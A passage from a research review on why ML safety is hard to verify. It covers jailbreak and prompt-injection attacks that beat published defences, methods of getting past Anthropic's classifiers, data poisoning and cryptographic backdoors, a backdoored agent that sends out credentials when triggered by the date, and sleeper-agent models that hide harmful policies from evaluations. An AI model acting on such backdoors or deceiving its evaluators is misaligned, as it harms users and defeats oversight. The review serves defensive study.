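is provable. The proof is the same search argument as before. Hasan draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

The theorem is correct, but the corollary does not follow from it. A verifier may be unable to prove the combined statement only because it cannot prove the part about complexity. Suppose the policy is that the string must end in 0. Half of all strings comply, so Hasan's assumption holds with $d = 1$, and some compliant strings are extremely complex. The verifier cannot prove that these strings are complex, but it can certify that each one complies by checking its last digit.

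More realistic policies can work the same way. Part of Hasan's motivation is autonomous driving, where a policy might require a minimum distance from obstacles. A detailed recording of a street may have very high complexity because of sensor noise. But if the recording includes the distances, checking the policy only means comparing numbers. Compliance may be very hard to check for other policies, but Hasan's theorem does not identify which ones.

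Hasan's proposed remedy also conflicts with the corollary. He recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output so that others can check it. In his definition, a verifier certifies a string when there is a valid proof for it. If some compliant strings had no proof that the verifier could accept, systems would have nothing to attach to them.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. It offers a general argument and five "pillars of impossibility", which range from computational complexity to geometry.

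Yao's computational argument is mostly correct. As in the hardness proofs for ReLU networks, Yao encodes a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables as a system that behaves safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. Checking that the system is safe on every input is therefore co-NP-complete.

Yao says that the difficulty persists when a small error rate is acceptable, but the proof covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$, which allow no errors at all across $2^m$ equally likely inputs. Yao also suggests that society will demand an error rate of at most $10^{-9}$, and places that rate in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But the range shrinks as $m$ grows, and it includes $10^{-9}$ only for inputs of at most 29 bits. A computer could test all 537 million of those. For larger inputs, testers could use random samples, though by the rule of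 three they would need about 3 billion tests without an error.

The geometric pillar is the claim that robustly safe ReLU networks have "measure zero", meaning that a randomly chosen setting of the parameters has no chance of being safe. A very small network refutes this. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(wx + b), \qquad x \in [0, 1],$$

and count an output above 1 as unsafe. If $w$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8. These settings fill a square with an area of 0.16, so they do not have measure zero, and they remain safe even if the input strays to 1.5.

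Yao's proof fails because it assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. If a network has a safety margin, a small enough change leaves most of it intact. The paper's own experiment also fits poorly with the claim that safe policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met a looser standard of safety, but a set of measure zero would have produced none. The paper's further results, that training will almost never reach a safe policy and that no finite amount of data can guarantee one, rely on the same claim and so need another justification.

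Yao also argues that, for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can make safe. This system does the opposite of what each technique produces when applied to a simple safe system. But a technique that replaces any system with one that always refuses would make Yao's system safe, just as refusing every prompt defeats every jailbreak.

The remaining arguments are weaker as proofs. Yao is right that learning about rare disasters from experience alone takes a great deal of data, but developers can also simulate disasters or write rules for them. Only informal arguments, without measurements, support the claims that safety rules contain too much information for any feasible network to store and that improving capability generally makes a system less safe.

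The general argument comes closer to a real problem. Yao argues that people use machine learning where they cannot write down all the rules, yet teaching a system to be safe requires examples that only a complete set of rules could supply. The second premise is too strong, because people can label photographs of cats without being able to define a cat, and a model trained on those labels may do well on new photographs. The lack of a definition gives good reason to doubt that anyone can prove perfect safety, but it does not show that no system can be safe.

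### Filters that must let innocent prompts through

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, exclude the filter that refuses everything. Their result covers filters that meet these conditions:

- The filter must accept, with high probability, prompts from a source that produces many different innocent ones.
- It must run much faster than the language model it protects.
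- Its designers can query the model while training the filter, but the filter does not have full access to the model's parameters when in use.

The result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

Under these assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones. A related limit applies to output filters, even those with more computing time than the model. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

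Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no fast filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model. A filter might still work well for a particular model, but its developer would need evidence about that model.

### Four kinds of limit

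Claims that verification is impossible often combine limits of different kinds, which have different remedies.

| Kind of limit | What it rules out | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | One method that settles every program, or every transformer with unlimited input | Limits on input, memory and running time |
| Computational | A method that is fast in every case, or a fast filter that works for every model | Models that are easier to verify, better methods, more computing time |
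| Statistical | Showing a very low failure rate with a modest number of tests | More tests, if the inputs in use come from the same source |
| No formal statement of the intention | A proof that the model does what its makers meant | Narrower requirements that people can state exactly |

The logical limit does not apply to the malware detector. A computer with unlimited speed and memory would remove the computational limit too, because it could compute the detector's verdict on every possible input. But the detector's developers would still have no list of correct answers to check those verdicts against.

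## Why do weaknesses remain after a model is trained against them?

When developers find inputs that fool a model, they can add them to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the model. This usually stops the attacks they found, but people who search for new ones often find them. New attacks still work partly because of whatever causes adversarial examples, which researchers still dispute, and partly because of how a model generalises from the attacks in its training data.

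### Many small changes add up

Imagine a simple malware detector that multiplies each of 1,000 input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.1. An attacker can change every input by 0.01 and moves each one in whichever direction lowers the score. The total falls by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0,$$

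although each change contributes only about 0.001. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the effect grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays the same. With the 150,528 colour values that VGG-16 takes, the same weights and changes would shift the score by about 150.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1 and each of the 1,000 inputs randomly moves up or down by 0.01, the score typically moves by about $0.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.03$. The chance of randomly producing the attacker's combination is one in $2^{1000}$, so a tester who adds random noise will almost certainly never find it.

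Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea on handwritten digits. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, which people could still read. The researchers then attacked neural networks by treating each network as linear near a given image. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. The researchers took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are too linear to resist these attacks.

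*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples directly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they did not, and that the network's output changed slope more often in the attacker's direction than in a random one. The linear explanation still holds for linear models, but it is at best a partial explanation for deep networks. It also does not make adversarial examples inevitable, since, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can at least represent a function that resists small changes.

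### Does geometry make them inevitable?

On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, even a small region lies close to almost every point. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied models that had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. If a model misclassifies 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, however the errors are arranged. Two random points are typically about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises the upper limit on the average distance to an error only to about 0.21.

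The limit comes from the isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions of a given size on a sphere, a round cap leaves the most points far away from it, and in high dimensions even a cap leaves very few. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses this to prove that if any classifier gives a class's label to at most half of the sphere, a random member of that class is almost certain to be misclassified or to have a near neighbour with a different label. This is because the classifier's other labels cover at least half of the sphere, and nearly every point is close to that half.

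This conclusion requires the class to be spread out. In 1,000 dimensions, less than 0.1% of the sphere may lie further than 0.1 from the other half, but the argument does not cover a class that sits entirely within that 0.1%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes results showing that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect classifiers if the inputs fill a high-dimensional cube and no class is too concentrated, but avoidable if the classes are localised enough. The theorem may not apply to photographs, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static.

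Errors on the concentric spheres are avoidable. A rule that measures a point's distance from the centre never makes a mistake, and no change smaller than half the gap between the spheres can cause one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method, trained on a modest amount of data, also produces a near-perfect classifier for this task, even under attack. The task is extremely difficult for standard networks to learn robustly in high dimensions. Geometry therefore explains why a low error rate gives so little protection, but it does not show that a model must make errors.

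Bad training cannot be the whole cause of these weaknesses. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that various untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

### Fragile features, too little data and small models

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weaknesses come from patterns in standard datasets that predict the label well but that people do not notice and a small change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images so that a trained classifier took, say, a dog for a cat, and then labeled the images as cats. A new classifier trained only on such images did well on ordinary photographs. In another experiment, they removed the fragile patterns from the training images. The resulting networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate, according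 to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

This would explain why an adversarial example for one model often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns. Researchers still disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are real features of the data and examines them under several kinds of training. On the other side, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people agreed with a machine's labels for adversarial images well above chance. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a model can avoid adversarial examples only by ignoring some useful evidence.

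A third explanation is that models have too little data to learn robust rules. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that networks trained on subsets of different sizes needed significantly more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on ordinary images. However, a larger dataset isn't always a remedy. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one.

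Bubeck and Sellke proposed a fourth explanation, the size of the model, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a small $L$ cannot react violently to small changes. Suppose the model has $p$ parameters and fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ inputs, more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms from the bound given in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026),

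$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit therefore takes roughly $d$ times as many parameters as fitting the data alone. For $n$ = 50,000 images with $d$ = 3,072 colour values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. The theorem assumes noisy labels and inputs that obey an isoperimetric condition like the one for spheres, though *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes some of these assumptions. The theorem implies that a small model can't be smooth if it fits noisy data too closely, and that a large model could be smooth but won't necessarily be.

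### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training tries to produce a robust model directly. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data. Adversarial training instead solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

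The maximum is the most damage an attacker can do with a change $\delta$ that moves no input by more than $\varepsilon$. The developer takes the minimum by choosing parameters that keep this damage as low as possible. In practice, a program alternates between altering each batch of examples to cause errors in the current model and adjusting the model to handle the altered examples correctly.

For the linear detector, the attacker's worst change to a malicious file can be calculated exactly. It always lowers the file's score by 1.0, so training only has to push every malicious file more than 1.0 above the threshold. For a deep network, finding the worst change exactly is as hard as the verification problems described earlier, so training has to use an approximate search. The model learns to resist the changes this search finds, but there may be worse ones within the same limits. The formula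 also does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind.

Training on examples found by even an approximate search works much better than training on random noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network against their quick attack, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% and 90.4%. But when the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

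RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the progress of this approach. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255. The figures below come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
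| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A combination of two networks | 95.19% | 69.71% |

This is real progress, and it supports the explanations based on data and size, because the most robust model is very large and was trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Yet an attacker can still make it fail on about one in five test images with changes that people would barely notice. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench is 42.66% accurate under attack and 75.22% on ordinary images. Every figure for accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. One model scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, which would have put it first, but 73.10% against a stronger set.

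### The cost in accuracy

A robust model may have to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector has one sturdy feature and 10,000 weak ones. The sturdy feature takes the value 1 or −1 and correctly classifies 95% of files. Each weak feature averages 0.03 for malicious files and −0.03 for benign ones, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. Alone, a weak feature is hardly better than a coin toss. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign correctly classifies 99.9% of files.

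An attacker can shift every weak feature of a malicious file by 0.06, far less than its normal variation, and so change their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The detector then misses 99.9% of malware. A detector that uses only the sturdy feature is unaffected, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1, but its accuracy on unaltered files is almost five percentage points lower. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a trade-off exists in a simple setting much like this one. They suggest that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from ordinary ones, and that these features correspond better to what people see.

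The proof does not establish how much accuracy is lost on real data. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found a substantial loss. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model in its comparison reaches 99.44% accuracy, and the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard makes about 11 times as many errors on ordinary images. RobustBench's own standard model is only about one percentage point more accurate than that robust model, and slightly less accurate than the combination of two networks, but it is smaller and was trained on less data. Some models trained to resist changes measured differently, by the total distance moved, lose little or no accuracy.

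For a malware detector, even a small loss of accuracy can produce many more false alarms, because nearly all files are harmless. In the earlier example of a million files, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would double the number of false alarms to nearly 20,000. A company might reasonably prefer the less robust detector if most of its attackers do not try to evade it.

### Defences that did not last

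Researchers have proposed many other defences, and others have broken most of those they examined closely. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences published at leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive attacks on their own work. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and each attack needed careful adjustment to its target, so a designer who tries only the usual attacks can easily miss the one that works.

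In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. They tested 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone makes a model act against its user by hiding instructions in material it will read, such as an email. For most of the defences, the previously published attack success rates were near zero. To attack them, the team ran automated searches with large amounts of computing power and held a competition with more than 500 participants.

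| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the new automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request or discourage harmful answers | Above 95% against all three |
| Training (3) | Fine-tuning on examples of attacks teaches the model to resist them | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (4) | A separate classifier checks the text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
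| Secret knowledge (2) | A hidden test shows whether outside text has taken control of the model | 76% against one, or 95% with full knowledge of it; the other gave almost no protection |

Attacks from a standard set of prompt injections succeeded only 2% of the time against one of the trained defences, but a search aimed at that defence raised the rate to 96%. The standard set contained already published attacks, so the 2% rate mainly measured the model's resistance to those. In a selection of cases used to compare people with automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

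Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the percentages aren't comparable between defences. The experiments tested whether a determined attacker could break a defence, but didn't measure the resources this would take. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though combining several filters did not stop their attacks.

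### Go, where the defence had every advantage

A robust system should be easier to build for the board game Go. The rules are exact, each player has a limited set of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Playing well in general also has no inherent conflict with playing well against an attacker, since the aim in both cases is to win.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program that learned to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by playing against a fixed copy of it. KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo did almost no searching ahead, and 973 out of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Yet the adversary lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not detect that the group was about to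 be captured. Human experts can beat KataGo with the same trick.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated KataGo with almost no search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched more. But the researchers trained the adversary further, and it beat the updated version. The new attack still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

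Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developer had done much more of this training. One new adversary won 91% of games against a version from December 2023, even though KataGo used 512 search steps per move, well above the number it needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. Another adversary used the ring attack again and won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps. The developer added both attacks to the training positions, but a further ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps.

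For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues simulated an arms race. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of games against every adversary it had trained against, using only a little search. Yet the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. A separate adversary, trained with no access to the earlier rounds and less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Both adversaries used rings. Human players could hardly tell some of the variations apart and found none of them harder to defend against.

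KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from the program's architecture, because a convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had not trained against it, won 2.5%. This makes KataGo's architecture an unlikely cause and suggests that self-play training may be responsible, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

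These results are hard to explain by a trade-off with accuracy or a lack of computing power. The training positions showed many rings, and a person who understood a few of them would have understood the rest. KataGo instead learned something that worked for the rings it was trained on and failed on slightly different ones. This is another case of underspecification, since many ways of judging a position can give the same results on every ring in the training data but different results on a new one.

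The defences did make KataGo harder to attack, especially when it searched further ahead. Defending against a known, fixed attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become fully robust if someone found a way to generate a large variety of attacks with less computing power.

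### Why retraining differs from patching

Suppose a program crashes when a file name has more than 255 characters. A programmer can add a line that rejects all longer names, including those nobody has tried, and other programmers can read it to check what it covers. The fix may still contain a mistake or cause a problem elsewhere, but they know which line to inspect.

Retraining gives a model examples rather than a rule. A thousand corrected examples specify the correct outputs for those thousand inputs, and the model's inductive bias determines how far the correction extends to other inputs. The correction might cover every variation of the attack or almost none, and nobody can tell how many from the new parameters. Usually the only practical way to check is to attack the model again.

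Retraining can also change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the attack, so the developer has to repeat earlier tests. Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the adversary and accepted that this might weaken its ordinary play. KataGo's developer, who had to protect its general strength, used only a few tenths of a percent. A programmer who adds a check on the length of file names rarely has to choose between fixing the flaw and preserving the program's general performance.

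Some weaknesses in trained systems can be patched with hand-written code. An earlier exploit tricked KataGo into passing while it was behind, which ended the game. The researchers could block this because passing is a single move, and a few lines of code can restrict when the program may make it. They had no such fix for the rings, because a hand-written rule would first have to identify which groups on the board are in danger, and that is a large part of what KataGo was supposed to learn. Similarly, a company can easily block a particular string of text that jailbreaks its chatbot, but not every other way of making the same request.

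### When a defence makes attacks expensive

A defence can be worth having even if somebody will eventually break it. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers that stop answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Its developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written description of harmful and permitted content.

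In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found ways around a system of this kind. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent by itself. The team therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. To save computing power, the next version used a smaller classifier to screen every conversation and passed only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a test that uses the protected model's internal activity and needs very little computing power.

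Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the original design, and one in about 198,000 attempts against the final version, which took 30 hours to find. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final version answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original design. It also required far less computing power.

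The drop in the rate of weaknesses, from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, is less certain than it looks. If the final system had been no better than the original, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic's own staff ran the study. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the paid programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a given area, for the version before the final one.

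Some of these attacks also make the model's answers less accurate, because a disguised request is harder to answer. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less.

Government testers have seen a similar change in several companies' models. For requests related to biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), though safeguards varied widely between models. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

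These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, who gave attackers ample resources and tested only whether they could succeed. Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower task than a general defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection, because they only have to recognise a few dangerous subjects and can be strict about those. Having to spend several hours of expert work to find a jailbreak will deter most casual misuse, but it is a modest expense for a well-funded group, especially if the jailbreak works on many different requests.

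## Can hidden behaviour be found by examining the model?

The weaknesses described so far mostly arise by accident, but somebody can also plant one. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Random tests will almost never include the trigger, so an auditor may do better to examine the model itself. This sometimes works very well, but no known method finds every backdoor. For some kinds of model, no practical method can exist if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

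### Poisoned data

Companies often train malware detectors on files that the public has submitted to services such as VirusTotal, and attackers can submit files too. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with 1% of a detector's training data. The detector then accepted 97% of the malicious files that carried a hidden mark.

These figures match an experiment in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). The attacker adds the mark, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless programs and submits them without changing any labels. Antivirus products correctly label these programs benign, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the mark with harmless software. The attacker then puts the same mark in his malware.

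Severi and colleagues used EMBER, a predecessor of EMBER2024 with 600,000 training files and 2,351 features. They marked 6,000 of the training files using eight of the features. A clean detector would have caught all the marked malicious files in the test, but the one trained on this data caught fewer than 3%. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

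A real attacker has to keep the programs working, and the researchers' tool could change only 17 of the features without breaking them. This limit made the attack slightly weaker, but poisoning 2% of the data instead of 1% made up for it. When the attacker also couldn't see the detector's parameters and could only query it, the detector still missed more than half of the marked malware. A much more restricted attacker, with a substitute model and a fifth of the training data, reduced detection by only about 11% with 1% poisoning and 40% with 4%.

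Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, poisoning would get harder as models and their datasets grew. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

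Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not on 100. In the largest models' training data, those 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the absolute number of poisoned examples also determines the success of attacks on AI agents. Its backdoored agent sends out credentials only when the system date is in 2026.

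Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They cite other work in which a model learned to respond to secret prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for suspicious phrases is only a partial defence.

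### Backdoors that efficient inspection cannot find

An attacker who trains the whole model has more options than one who only contributes data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

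One way to do this uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the normal verdict if the signature is valid. An ordinary application has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature, so the classifier otherwise behaves as before.

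This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm that can only submit inputs will find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the parameters might notice the checker, because the construction does not hide it. But without the secret key, they could not find an input that triggers the backdoor, even if they had seen other people's altered applications.

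A white-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist for a much narrower class of models. One example, called random Fourier features, classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$ and adds up the results. The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$.

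The company can run this training honestly on the bank's data and tamper only with the random numbers. It chooses them so that adding a secret vector $k$ to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, which reverses the verdict. To distinguish these numbers from properly random ones, the bank would have to solve a problem as hard as certain lattice problems, which underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.

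Neither kind of network is much like a modern language model, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The white-box backdoor is also easy to copy, unlike the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$.

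The result also limits proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, but a malicious trainer could give them an undetectable backdoor. Every input to a backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example nearby, so a sound verifier would never certify that classifier as robust. If the verifier were also efficient and certified many of the honestly trained classifiers, its verdicts could be used to distinguish them from the backdoored ones, and the backdoor would not be undetectable. Such a verifier could therefore certify almost none of the honestly trained classifiers either. This limit applies to typical models from such a training method, whereas Wurm's complexity result for trigger detection concerns the worst case.

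An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers rules that allow endless different triggers, such as any text in a certain style. The model learns these rules only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training, so an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

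However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An investigator may have some after an attack, but an auditor examining a new model usually has none. Kaneko's theorem is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, replied to the 2022 result by showing that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some large limit, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

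$$(x + u) + (y - u).$$

The correct answer is the same, but the program works on randomly chosen sums. If errors are independent, it gets all three calculations right with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. The user repeats this with new values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, so the chance of an error quickly falls towards zero. Planting a wrong answer for one particular pair $x$ and $y$ would achieve almost nothing, because the program would hardly ever receive that pair.

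A model's user can do something similar if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, if they follow a linear function $f$, then $f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$ for any $u$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for correct answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. These assumptions are about the world, not the model, so a malicious trainer cannot break them. The method also needs only black-box access to the model.

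Neither malware nor ordinary language has a known structure of this kind. Randomised smoothing is no substitute, because the noisy copies it uses all stay close to the original input. An attacker who trained the model could corrupt its outputs for all inputs in that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its average accuracy.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known study of backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). One of their models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but followed a hidden, harmful policy when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger looks harmless, whereas traditional backdoors rely on rare or odd strings of text.

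According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the backdoor triggers. The models then looked safe in evaluations but retained the harmful behaviour.

Later researchers had more success with detection. When a model processes a prompt, its units produce numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple detector that uses a weighted sum of these numbers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used such probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to switch to its hidden policy. They could fit the probes without examples of the trigger or of any harmful behaviour.

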